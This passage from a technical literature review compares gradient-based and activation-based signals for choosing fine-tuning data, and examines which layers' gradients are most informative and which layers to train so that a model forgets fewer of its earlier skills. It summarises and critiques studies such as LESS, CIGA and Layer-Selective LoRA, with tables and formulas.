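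The directions don't show which kind of solution would improve the model, so the researchers fine-tuned it briefly on about 1,000 examples from each end of each direction and kept the end that gave the best result. Across 20 candidates for Llama, scores from these short runs correlated at 0.73 with scores after full training. The table compares the accuracy of models trained on data from the chosen end with that of models trained on the same amount of random data from the pool.

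| Model and training data | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1,000 random | 30.6% | 76.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama, 1,000 selected | 34.5% | 77.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen, 10,000 random | 50.0% | 86.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen, 10,000 selected | 60.8% | 84.5% | 28.0% |

Qwen improved a lot on MATH-500 and AMC, although its GSM8K score fell slightly. Grouping the same solutions by text embeddings didn't work. Kang and colleagues divided the pool into two clusters and then into eight, and trained Llama on each cluster, but none beat a similar amount of random data by even one point on average. The model's activations therefore capture something about maths solutions that the embeddings miss, as the gradients did in Jung and colleagues' study.

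These results don't quite show that activations are enough. Activations supplied the candidates, but the final choice was based on short training runs with scored answers. The reported correlation is for MATH-500, which is also one of the final tests, so the choice of direction may have been partly fitted to it. The main comparisons didn't include a gradient method. Because the vectors joined all the layers, the study also can't show whether the middle ones mattered most.

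In another experiment, Kang and colleagues chose training prompts using only activations from a middle layer, without answers or gradients. They recorded Mistral-7B's activations at layer 15 of 32 on 1,494 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. They then picked 100 prompts whose activations were as far apart as possible and trained the model to refuse them. Afterwards it refused 498 of 2,000 new attacks, slightly more than the 461 it refused after training on 100 random jailbreaks.

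### Where hidden states did no better than random selection

The clearest evidence against activations comes from data pruning, cutting a task's training set down to its most useful examples. In *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, Du, Song and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states, gradients and training dynamics, such as how the loss on an example changes during training. They trained more than 1,200 models to detect hate speech, answer common-sense questions or summarise conversations, keeping 5% to 70% of the data.

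Methods that selected training data using hidden states did about as well as random selection or worse on every task, especially when they kept little data. Taking the hidden states from a model already fine-tuned on the task made little difference. LESS and another gradient-based method did well on most tasks.

Du and colleagues explain this by analysing a simple two-way classifier. If two posts have almost the same hidden state, a pruning method might discard one as a duplicate even if only one is labelled hateful. Their gradients would point in opposite directions because their labels differ. Easy examples have small gradients and so look alike, while those near the boundary between the classes stand out.

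The label may account for much of the gradients' advantage. On the hate-speech task, Du and colleagues applied the same selection rule to losses and to gradients, keeping 30% of the examples each time. The two selections shared 75% of their examples, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Computing a loss requires the label but no separate gradient for each example. Hidden states that included the label might also have closed some of the gap.

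Sensitivity to labels also caused a problem on the hate-speech data, where only about 10% of the posts were hateful and LESS selected very few of those. LESS did well on this task only when the researchers forced it to keep the original proportion of hateful posts.

Du and colleagues took hidden states only from the last layer, and their models were small. The two that wrote summaries had 125 million and 350 million parameters. The results are a good reason not to use last-layer states for pruning, but we can't tell from them how well middle-layer states would have worked.

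### Detecting a feature and changing it

The better signal may depend on whether the aim is to detect a feature in a model or to change it. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) studied both on 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks covered features such as grammatical person, the gender of a pronoun and the language of a text.

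They compared three signals: activations, gradients with respect to activations, and gradients with respect to weights. For gender, they took sentences in which the next word could be "she" or "he" and recorded each signal for both words. The simplest version of their method averages the differences between the "she" and "he" signals, giving one direction per signal. To test detection, they checked whether similarity to that direction separated "she" examples from "he" examples, and both from neutral text. To test intervention, they added the direction to the activations or weights and measured how much the probability of the intended word changed. They limited the strength of each change so that the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

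Activations were best for detection, and weight gradients were best for intervention. Activation gradients were about twice as effective as activations at changing the model's output, even though both directions were added in the same place. That advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used all the layers together instead of picking one. Picking one layer also helped detection. In 84% of comparisons, the layer that did best on validation data beat all the layers together on new data.

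Drechsel and Herbold recorded activations and gradients at different positions in the text. Before the model reads "she" or "he", its activations are the same for either word, so they had to fill in the word and record the activation there. The gradient depends on the word through the loss, so they could record it one position earlier, where the model makes its prediction. An activation recorded after the model has read "she" may be a poor guide to making the model write "she".

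They checked this with sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many candidate features. Selecting features from activations at the earlier position raised their average effect on the probability from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the average effect for the gradient methods. Position therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

Forgetting happens because training changes the weights, so predicting it is more like intervention than detection. The study therefore mildly supports gradients. But adding one chosen direction and checking the next word is very different from fine-tuning a model on a new task and retesting its old skills.

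*TRACE* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two signals. It first updates the weights using examples of the target task, then measures how much this changes the activations for each candidate. It selects the candidates whose activations change most like those of the target examples. The paper reports better results than existing methods, particularly on complex tasks with little data. However, the method needs a training step before it can compare the changes in activations.

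### What a fair comparison needs

To tell whether gradients or activations carry more information about a skill, a study would have to take both from the same layer and the same tokens, and compute both with access to the answer. The vectors should be equally long, because a longer one can preserve more detail, and the two methods should have the same computing budget. The comparisons of LESS with hidden states meet only one of these five conditions.

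| Condition | LESS | Hidden states in Xia and colleagues | RDS+ in Ivison and colleagues and in Nayak and colleagues | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer | LoRA matrices throughout the network | Last layer | Last layer | No |
| Same tokens | Average over the answer | Last token | Weighted average over prompt and answer | No |
| Access to the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same vector size | 8,192 numbers per saved copy | At most half as many | At most half as many | No |
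| Same compute | Forward and backward passes, repeated for each saved copy | Forward passes only | One forward pass | No |

The first, second and fourth differences probably favour LESS, so it is impressive that RDS+ comes so close. The difference in compute also favours LESS when both methods search the same pool.

Du and colleagues' experiments don't give activations and gradients the same access to the answer, which their own analysis suggests is important, and don't take both from the same layer. Drechsel and Herbold come closest to a fair test. With their simplest method, each signal could use any single layer or all of them, and both had access to the answer. Activations and activation gradients also have the same number of entries. The remaining differences are the token position and the extra computation for the backward pass. The results from Skean and colleagues, Shu and colleagues,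 and Kang and colleagues can't establish whether activations are enough, because their main comparisons don't include a gradient method.

For short answers, no study can meet all five conditions. Suppose the answer is the single token "837". At the position where the model predicts this token, the gradient can contain the correct answer but the activation can't. Recording the activation one token later lets it contain the answer, but then the two signals come from different tokens. With long answers, averaging both signals over the whole answer mostly avoids the problem.

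Yang and colleagues recorded which multiple-choice questions each model forgot, so their questions could be used to test which signal predicts forgetting. Even a fair comparison on data selection wouldn't show that. One could rank the questions a model had mastered by how similar their activations were to those of the training questions, layer by layer, and check whether the ranking picked out the forgotten ones as well as the gradients did. Activation similarity can't show whether training would help or harm performance on a question, but that might matter little in a case like Qwen2.5 3B on MMLU, where nearly all the mastered questions had opposed gradients.

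## Which layers give the most informative gradients

LESS compares gradients from the whole network, so its results don't show whether some layers' gradients are more useful than others. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, make the best case for the middle layers. They chose training data using the gradients of one layer, which was near the middle of the network on every task, and the resulting models scored slightly higher on average than models trained on data chosen by LESS.

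Other researchers have found the most useful gradients in early layers, late layers or almost anywhere, depending on the task, the model and how they compared the gradients. None of these studies measured which skills a model kept. There is some support for the separate parts of the claim that middle-layer gradients capture retained skills better than activations do, but none of the studies tested the whole claim.

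### The case for one middle layer

Gu and colleagues started from a weakness in methods like LESS. Rewording the examples that represent the target task, without changing their content, may lead the method to select very different training data. On HellaSwag, for instance, the instruction can ask for the best ending or for the most natural next sentence without changing the task. When the researchers tried five wordings with LLaMA-2-7B, two LESS selections shared on average little more than a third of their examples.

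Their method, CIGA, looks for a layer whose gradients are large but don't change much with the wording:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on a random 5% of the candidate data.
2. Write each example of the target task in five ways. For each version $j$ of example $i$, compute the update $\Gamma^{(j)}_{i,\ell}$ that the Adam optimiser would make to layer $\ell$.
3. For each layer, measure the average size of these updates, $\mu_\ell$, and how far they spread around the mean update for the same example, $\sigma_\ell$:

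$$\mu_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\lVert \Gamma^{(j)}_{i,\ell}\rVert, \qquad \sigma_\ell^2 = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\lVert \Gamma^{(j)}_{i,\ell} - \bar\Gamma_{i,\ell}\rVert^2 .$$

4. Express both as a number of standard deviations above or below the average layer, written $\hat\mu_\ell$ and $\hat\sigma_\ell$, and choose the layer with the highest score

$$S_\ell = \hat\mu_\ell - 0.7\,\hat\sigma_\ell .$$

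For example, a layer whose gradients are 1 standard deviation above average in size and 0.5 above in spread scores 0.65. A layer whose gradients are larger (1.5) but also more spread out (2) scores 0.1.

CIGA then ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity of their gradients at the chosen layer and merges this ranking with one based on text embeddings from a separate model. The chosen layers were always between layers 12 and 16 of the 32 in LLaMA-2-7B, and between layers 18 and 23 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B-Base.

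The table shows how much the selections overlapped across the five wordings, and the average score on five tests after training on the selected 5% of the data. Overlap is the number of examples that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either. TracIn is an older method that adds up dot products of gradients from several saved copies of the model.

| Selection method | LLaMA-2-7B overlap | LLaMA-2-7B score | Qwen3-4B overlap | Qwen3-4B score |
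|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | | 45.73 | | 72.37 |
| TracIn | 49.06% | 46.16 | 35.68% | 72.16 |
| LESS | 48.24% | 46.39 | 40.03% | 72.98 |
| CIGA, gradients only | 56.44% | 47.15 | 46.96% | 73.26 |
| CIGA | 58.33% | 47.84 | 48.68% | 73.40 |

Most of the gain in overlap comes from the gradients, since leaving out the text embeddings lowers the overlap by less than two points. Some of the gain follows from the study's design, because Gu and colleagues chose a layer whose gradients were stable across five wordings and then measured the overlap on those same wordings. The gain also varies between tasks. With Qwen3 on the multilingual TyDiQA test, LESS had a higher overlap than their method (62.75% versus 50.03%).

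The gains in test scores are small. With gradients alone, CIGA beat LESS by 0.76 points on LLaMA-2 and 0.28 on Qwen3. The full method's lead on LLaMA-2 was 1.45 points, but this depended on a weight of 0.7 in the layer score, a value the researchers chose using TyDiQA, one of the five tests. With weights of 0.1, 0.4 or 1.0, the lead was 0.3 to 0.7 points.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the layers with the highest layer scores are also the best for choosing data. They selected data with every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B, one layer at a time, and tested the resulting models on MMLU. The layer score peaked at around layer 15, and the models trained on data selected with the middle layers also did best. This is the most direct evidence for using the middle layers, but it comes from one test on one model. Using the best three or five layers instead of one changed the average score by at most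 0.22 points, so a single layer seems to be enough.

CIGA's results don't show that gradients are better than activations. The semantic-similarity baseline took its vectors from MiniLM, a small outside model, and it scored higher than CIGA on school maths problems with LLaMA-2 (21.91 to 19.64). Gu and colleagues also tested the models on the tasks they had selected data for, which measures learning rather than retention.

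### Other tasks, other layers

Researchers also use gradients to find training examples that harm a model, such as those with wrong labels. In 2022 Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues argued that the gradients of the word vectors at the bottom of the network work best for this. They suggested that in higher layers the gradients of different examples tend to cancel out. If two examples have gradients of 1.0 and −0.9 for the same weight, training barely changes that weight, but the weight still contributes heavily to any score that multiplies gradients together.

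Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this on four models and eight language-understanding tasks. They gave some training examples wrong labels, fine-tuned the model and scored each example by how well its gradient agreed with those of validation examples. They then removed the lowest-scoring 30% and trained again. The amount of cancellation in a layer had little or no correlation with the retrained model's accuracy.

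The table shows which layers worked best with each of three ways of comparing gradients. TracIn uses their dot product, DataInf also corrects for the curvature of the loss, and cosine similarity ignores the size of the gradients. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Dot product | Cosine | DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (24 layers) | Word vectors | 12–17 | 18–23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (28 layers) | 7–13 | 7–13 | 0–6 and 7–13 |
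| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | 0–7 | 0–7 and 8–15 | 8–15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | None beat random removal | None beat random removal | 4–7, level with random removal |

Vitel and Chhabra conclude that middle attention layers are often more reliable than the word vectors. Their results for Qwen and Mistral fit this if "middle" includes much of the first half of the network. RoBERTa's best layers were mostly later, and the gradients did not help on Llama.

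The classification head, the last part of the network, usually did worst. On Mistral, the best layers led to accuracy 10% to 15% higher than the worst. But the head's poor results were partly due to how the researchers combined the scores. They averaged each training example's score over all the validation examples, which lets a few very large values dominate. This obscured useful information about wrong labels in the head's gradients. When the researchers instead used each validation example's scores to vote for the lowest-scoring training examples, the head's dot-product scores rose from twelfth place to first on Mistral, and from tenth to second on RoBERTa.

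Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, found the opposite of a middle-layer advantage on another task. They tested whether gradients could be used to match a text to the training example it came from, using a 1.2-billion-parameter model and 988 of its training examples. Each text came with five candidates that used similar words, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They compared the full gradient with the gradients of 113 components: seven weight matrices in each of 16 layers, plus the word vectors.

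When the query was a close paraphrase of the original prompt and answer, the full gradient found the right example 99.3% of the time, and the gradient of nearly every single component did about as well. A harder version paraphrased only the prompt and let the model write a new answer. The full gradient's accuracy fell to 21.8%, barely above guessing. Among single components, those in the first and last layers did best, and those in the middle layers did worse.

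A small set of components reached about 36% on the harder version, so adding the rest of the gradient seems to have obscured a useful signal. That figure may be somewhat high, because Hinterleitner and colleagues appear to have picked the components using the same queries they used for scoring. The average for each type of component was also low, between 19.8% and 25.6%, so the dip in the middle is a small difference among weak results.

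The two tasks need different information, which may explain why this result differs from CIGA's. Gu and colleagues wanted gradients that stay the same when only the wording changes. Hinterleitner and colleagues needed gradients that could tell one particular training example from four similar ones. If middle-layer gradients contain less detail about the exact text, that would help with the first task but make it harder to tell similar examples apart.

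### Useful gradients at both ends

The gradient of the output layer, the final matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for each token, takes the least compute. Like the gradient of any linear map, it combines the error with the activation. The error can be calculated directly from the predicted probabilities, which the model already computes when it processes the text, so this gradient doesn't require a backward pass.

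Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, used it to replace the gradients in LESS, which made collecting them almost 18 times faster. They tested four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks, choosing from a pool of about 197,000 examples. LESSER and LESS chose very different examples. When each chose 5,000 for Llama 2 7B, the two sets shared only 214 to 505, depending on the task.

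Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the full gradient's information the output layer contains. They ranked candidates by how similar their gradients were to those of the target task, first using the output layer alone and then adding the other layers one by one from the top. The ranking from the output layer had a median correlation of 0.52 with the ranking from the full gradient. Including the upper half of the layers raised the correlation only to 0.65, so the lower half contributes a lot to the full ranking. But they didn't test the middle layers on their own, so we can't tell whether those contribute more than the lowest ones.

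Comparing LESSER with RDS+, the activation method from the last section, is a fairly direct test of what the error adds to an activation. Both use the same final hidden states, but LESSER multiplies each one by the error, and RDS+ also includes the prompt's tokens. Zhang and colleagues computed the full gradients of batches of 128 examples selected by each method, subtracted the average gradient of random batches, and compared the results with those of batches chosen by LESS. The median similarity was 0.29 for LESSER and 0.03 for RDS+. Two batches from LESS had a similarity of 0.53.

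So the error preserves much more of the full gradient's information than the hidden state alone does. Greater similarity to LESS doesn't necessarily mean the selected data is better, because that similarity is itself based on gradients. With 10,000 selected examples, the average test score over the four models and five tasks was 54.7 for LESS, 54.4 for LESSER, 54.3 for RDS+ and 53.6 for random data. LESSER and RDS+ differed by only 0.1 points, despite their large difference in gradient similarity.

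In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) used gradients from every layer to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They paired each question with a fixed reply such as "Sure" and computed the gradient of the loss on that reply. For each layer, they measured how similar this gradient was to the average gradients for questions the model had answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer. A small classifier then made the prediction from these similarities.

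The table shows how often the classifier correctly told right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, for three of the eleven models.

| Layers used | Qwen2.5 7B | Falcon3 10B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.8% | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| Last 5 | 75.7% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| First 5 | 74.6% | 75.3% | 75.6% |

Across all the models, the last five layers kept 98% to 99% of the full accuracy, and the first five kept 96% to 97%. Both figures look high partly because guessing would be right half the time. Counting only accuracy above 50%, the last five layers of Qwen2.5 7B kept about 96% and the first five kept about 92%. The two groups thus gave nearly the same information, although Kamat and colleagues describe the signal as concentrated in the last five layers. They didn't test a group from the middle.

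Gradients clearly outperformed activations from the same model, scoring 76.8% against 70.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. However, the activation probe was a weak baseline. It used only the last layer, and in all eleven models it did worse than checking how confident the model was in its answer.

Gradients from the first layers may work so well because, unlike activations, they also depend on the layers above. For example, the gradient at layer 3 depends on what layer 30 does with layer 3's output. Gradients are therefore useful at almost any depth, but they are a poor tool for locating a skill, because an informative gradient at one layer may reflect a computation much higher up.

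### Large gradients and informative gradients

The most informative layer can depend on whether a comparison counts the gradients' size or only their direction. In Vitel and Chhabra's tests on RoBERTa-large, dot products, which depend on size, worked best on the word vectors, while cosine similarity, which ignores size, worked best in layers 12 to 17. CIGA chooses a layer partly for its large gradients, then compares only their directions.

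Size also affects any comparison that joins several layers together. Suppose two examples have the gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$ in one layer, and $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ in another. In the second layer the gradients are exact opposites. But the cosine similarity of the joined gradients is

$$\frac{100 - 1}{101} \approx 0.98,$$

so the disagreement almost vanishes. The lower layers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may have contributed so much to the full ranking because their gradients were large, rather than because they were especially informative.

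The layers with the largest gradients can change with the way someone writes the training answers. Li, Li and Zhou (2024), in *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, computed gradients for the attention matrices of ten models. They used the same questions with three kinds of target answer: the bare answer, the answer with brief reasoning, and the answer with detailed reasoning written by GPT-4o. They measured size by the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. (Singular values are the strengths of the separate directions that make up a matrix.)

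With bare answers, the early layers had larger gradients, and gradient size changed sharply from one layer to the next. For one type of attention matrix in Qwen2-1.5B, gradient size differed between neighbouring layers by an average of 17.32 on a set of algebra questions. The difference was 2.36 with brief reasoning and 0.64 with detailed reasoning. A researcher who used bare answers could conclude that algebra depends mainly on the early layers, even though no layer would stand out with detailed reasoning.

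Longer answers tend to have smaller gradients, so answer length may explain part of this change. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Li and colleagues did not see the same pattern when they used longer passages from Wikipedia instead.

Gradient size can still be informative. The researchers also built irrelevant reasoning by mixing sentences from the answers to different questions. On common-sense questions, the gradients for correct and irrelevant reasoning differed in size by 41% to 50% on average. The differences were greatest in the first five layers, so the middle layers were not the most sensitive by this measure either.

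A follow-up study, *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), separates the size of a gradient from the spread of its directions. It measures the spread by the effective rank, which applies the G-Vendi formula to the gradient's singular values, scaled to add up to 1. A gradient with singular values 4 and 0 and another with 2 and 2 both have a nuclear norm of 4, but the first has an effective rank of 1 and the second has an effective rank of 2.

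The table compares averages over the layers of Qwen2.5-7B for the value projections, a type of attention matrix. In each dataset, Li and colleagues compared the 200 examples that scored highest on a quality measure with the 200 that scored lowest.

| Dataset and quality measure | Nuclear norm, high / low | Effective rank, high / low |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM, rated by a reward model | 2.1 / 7.8 | 113.2 / 36.9 |
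| Magpie, rated by difficulty | 3.0 / 3.1 | 118.0 / 102.7 |

In WizardLM, gradient size and effective rank both differ between the two groups. In Magpie, a cleaner dataset, the gradients are almost the same size in both groups but their effective rank still differs, so measuring size alone would miss the difference.

Effective rank also has a weakness as a measure of quality, because it may partly reflect the length of the answer. Katz and colleagues proved that a gradient's rank can't exceed the number of tokens, so longer answers, which harder problems tend to have, allow a higher effective rank.

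The position of the largest gradients also depends on the type of model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, gradient size varied with depth in roughly the same way from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. With school maths problems as training data, for example, gradients were largest in the middle layers of both the smallest and the largest model. The same data produced quite different patterns in the Llama and Gemma models. A peak in the middle layers may therefore reflect a model's design or earlier training more than the skill being trained. This is another reason for caution with Fisher scores, which measure only gradient size.

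Li and colleagues found that the gradients of neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity close to zero, but this doesn't mean the layers contain different information. An entry in one layer's matrix needn't correspond to the same entry in the next, so even two layers that do similar work could have gradients with a cosine similarity near zero. Vitel and Chhabra made a more meaningful comparison by checking whether different layers gave similar scores to the same training examples. They found that layers close together mostly did, while early, middle and late layers often gave different scores.

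### The combined claim

A full test of the claim would have to compare middle-layer gradients with those of other layers and with the same model's activations, then check which best predicts the skills that survive. The table shows how much of this each study did.

| Study | Task | Models | Layers with the most useful gradients | Compared with the same model's activations? | Retention measured? |
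|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Choosing training data | LLaMA-2-7B, Qwen3-4B | Middle: 12–16 of 32, 18–23 of 36 | No | No |
| Vitel and Chhabra | Finding wrong labels | Four, up to 7B | Early to middle in two models, mostly later in one, unclear in one | No | No |
| Hinterleitner and colleagues | Matching text to its source | One, 1.2B | First and last, when the model wrote the answer | No | No |
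| Zhang and colleagues | Choosing training data | Four, 3B to 7B | Middle not tested alone; output layer close to LESS on scores | Yes, last layer only | No |
| Kamat and colleagues | Predicting wrong answers | Eleven, 1B to 12B | Last five slightly ahead of first five; middle not tested alone | Yes, last layer only | No |

None of these five studies compared gradients with the model's own activations at a middle layer. The study with the best evidence for middle-layer gradients didn't test activations. Two others did, but took them only from the last layer, where Skean and colleagues found that activations perform worse than those from earlier layers on nearly every task.

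The closest evidence on retention comes from Huang and colleagues' experiment with an invented ranking task. Retention was better when gradients interfered less with each other. They measured these gradients in the first layer because the model did the task there. This suggests that the best layer for predicting retention may vary with the skill, in which case no fixed range of middle layers would work for every skill.

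Researchers could also test the layers directly using the questions that Yang and colleagues' models forgot. They could rank questions by each layer's term of the dot product separately, comparing only questions on which the model had been equally confident. If the middle layers are the most informative, their terms should identify the forgotten questions better than the terms from an equal number of layers at either end.

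## Whether the choice of layers to train decides which skills survive

Freezing a layer keeps its weights fixed while the rest of the network trains, which removes the layer's term from the first-order formula for forgetting. If changes to a few layers cause most of the forgetting, freezing those layers should let a model learn a new task and keep more of its old skills. Researchers test this by training only some of the layers and then measuring both the new skill and the old ones.

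Testing whether the choice of layers matters requires two controls. The models compared must score similarly on the new task, because a model that learns less of it will usually forget less too. The chosen layers must also preserve old skills better than an equal number picked at random, because training fewer layers might protect those skills whichever layers they are.

In the one study here with both controls, choosing the layers well raised scores on common-sense tests by 1.4 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. But researchers disagree about which layers to train, and the learning rate seems to matter about as much as the choice of layers.

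### Training the most sensitive layers

In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed Layer-Selective LoRA, which adds trainable matrices to only some layers. They first measured each layer's Fisher score on the new task, either maths or writing code. In the Llama models, the scores were generally high in the early layers, fell with depth and rose again in the last few, so the middle layers were not the most sensitive.

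A Fisher score indicates how strongly a model's predictions react to small changes in a layer's weights. If training changes the weights by $\delta$, the predictions shift by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix and the shift is a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose one weight has a Fisher value of 4 and another has a value of 1. Changing the first by 0.1 shifts the predictions by 0.02, but the second has to change by 0.2 to have the same effect. Training sensitive layers might therefore teach a task with smaller changes to the weights, which could explain why it does less damage. Pang and colleagues don't test this explanation. Their scores also come from the new task, so they don't show how much the old skills depend on the same layers.

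Fisher scores require a backward pass, so Pang and colleagues instead chose the layers with a measure based on activations, which takes less compute. For each layer, they computed the cosine similarity $s_\ell$ between the vector that enters it and the vector that leaves it, at the last token of the prompt. They averaged $s_\ell$ over 100 prompts and trained only the layers where the average was below 0.85. Scoring the layers of Llama-3.2-3B took 2.8 seconds. Gromov and colleagues used a similar measure to decide which layers to delete.

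Layers with lower similarity tended to have higher Fisher scores, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91 across four models and two tasks. Pang and colleagues also prove, under several assumptions, that a layer's Fisher score is at least $A_\ell(1-s_\ell)$. But the constant $A_\ell$ differs between layers, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the two measures rank the layers in the same order.

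These correlations give some support to the view that activations are enough, at least for ranking layers. The study didn't test choosing layers directly by their Fisher scores, so we can't tell whether using gradients to choose them would have protected old skills better.

The table gives each model's average score on three tests of common sense, before and after training on maths.

| Model | Before | All layers trained | Random layers trained | Selected layers trained |
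|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.1 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.0 | 25.4 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 46.2 |

Training only the selected layers protected common sense, and the models still learned about as much maths. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average maths score was 65.8 with ordinary LoRA on all layers and 66.9 with selected layers. In every model, the three training methods scored within 1.6 points of each other on maths.

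Ordinary LoRA lowered the 3B model's common-sense score by 15.3 points, while the selective version lowered it by only 1.0. Training random layers lowered it by 2.4, so about 90% of the benefit came from training fewer layers. Mistral-7B is much better evidence that location matters, because random layers provided only about 16% of the benefit there, though the model still ended 18 points below where it started. Pang and colleagues report one random-layer score per model, without a spread, so another random draw might have changed these percentages.

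The common-sense scores may also depend on whether the model gives its answers in the expected format. Llama-3-8B started at 32.0, far below the smaller 3B model, but training it on code with ordinary LoRA raised its score to 61.7. Code is unlikely to teach that much common sense, so the untrained model probably struggled with the format. After ordinary training on maths, it scored 18.5% on Social IQA, a three-option test on which guessing would score about 33%. Some of the forgetting in the table may therefore be a failure to answer properly, even though the model still has the skill.

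### Training the middle

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, recommend nearly the opposite. They divided the layers of OLMo2 models into five equal segments and added LoRA matrices to different combinations of them, keeping the total number of trained parameters roughly constant. Training middle segments gave the best scores on GSM8K, the school maths test. The 7B model scored 37.5% with one middle segment trained and 28% with all layers trained. The gains were smaller in the 13B model (30% against 27%) and the 32B model (32% against 29%). Training only the first fifth of the layers gave 22% in the 13B model and 25% in the 32B model.

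The best combination differed in each of these models, so a range of layers fixed in advance might have gained less. "Middle" only loosely describes the best segment in the 7B model. Zhao and colleagues call it upper-middle, but in their notation it is the second fifth from the input, or roughly layers 7 to 13 of 32.

The measure of retention was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The table gives the results for OLMo2-13B on two collections of instructions.

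| Layers trained | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.53 | 13.58 |
| Third and fourth fifths | 14.54 | 13.60 |
| First fifth | 14.61 | 13.63 |
| Last fifth | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| All | 14.70 | 13.76 |

The order is the same on both collections, but the differences are tiny. A perplexity of 14.54 means the model typically gives the next token a probability of about 6.88%, compared with about 6.80% for a perplexity of 14.70. Both columns come from the same trained models, and Zhao and colleagues give no error bars, so we can't tell whether a second training run would produce the same order.

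A larger problem is that training all the layers caused almost no forgetting by this measure, so there was little for middle-layer training to prevent. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model can still follow an instruction or finish a calculation. The study gives reasonable evidence that training the middle layers of OLMo2 works well for learning school maths, but very little evidence that it protects other skills.

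Both methods outperformed training every layer, although one favours layers near the two ends and the other favours the middle. Training fewer layers may help in both cases, and the best layers to train may depend on the model. OLMo2 did poorly when researchers trained only the first or last fifth of its layers, but Pang and colleagues studied Llama and Mistral. Neither group tried the other's way of choosing layers.

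### Where fine-tuning changes a model most

Another way to locate forgetting is to find where fine-tuning changes the network most. In OLMo2-13B, Zhao and colleagues found that weights changed roughly twice as much in the last layer as in the early layers. They conclude that catastrophic forgetting happens mainly in the final layers.

In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) looked for this pattern in 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa compared each model's activations before and after fine-tuning at seven depths, then fitted a straight line to the amount of change against depth. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard runs, meaning the change increased towards the output.

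The design of the experiment partly explains that near-unanimity. Some of the standard runs froze the bottom half of the network, and others varied the learning rate by layer, which normally gives the lower layers smaller steps. But the pattern also appeared when every layer had the same learning rate. The last layer's share of the measured change depended on the model, averaging 98% in GPT-2 medium and 47% in Pythia-160m.

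Later layers might change more simply because they receive larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled every update so that each layer's weights moved by the same proportion:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert} = 0.001 \quad\text{for every layer } \ell .$$

The result depended on whether the model's layers were sequential, with attention passing its output to the feed-forward network, or parallel, with both parts reading the same input. With equal steps, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 combinations of model and training task for the sequential models but, by Billa's count, in only 2 of 8 for the parallel ones. The table gives the slopes for ordinary next-token training.

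| Model | Design | Standard training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |

So unequal updates explain the whole pattern in Pythia-160m but none of it in GPT-2. In larger models, the gap between the designs reversed. With equal steps, the slope was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, although Billa describes the gap as narrowing at this size.

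Even with equal steps, a positive slope doesn't necessarily mean the important changes happen in the later layers, because training a low layer also changes the activations above it. Billa also didn't test old skills, so the study shows where activations change but not which changes cause forgetting.

The layers that change most in training may not be the ones a model needs most. In the 2026 paper *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, LoRA changed layers 1 to 6 and 37 to 39 of Qwen3-14B most (counting from 0). The layers whose removal did the most harm were 0, 6, 8, 17, 29 and 30. Only layer 6 is on both lists. In Qwen3-32B, the two lists shared only layers 6 and 63.

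*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) is too unreliable to count as evidence for the middle layers, though it reports the greatest drift there. It describes experiments on 20 recent models, half of them closed, but doesn't explain how an outside researcher fine-tuned closed models such as Claude Fable 5. Its reference list places one article at a "Micro-Conference on Machine Learning", apparently a garbled version of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper also gives Llama 4 Scout the same coding score, 35.1%, after training on maths alone and after training on maths and then medicine.

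### Reinforcement learning in a single layer

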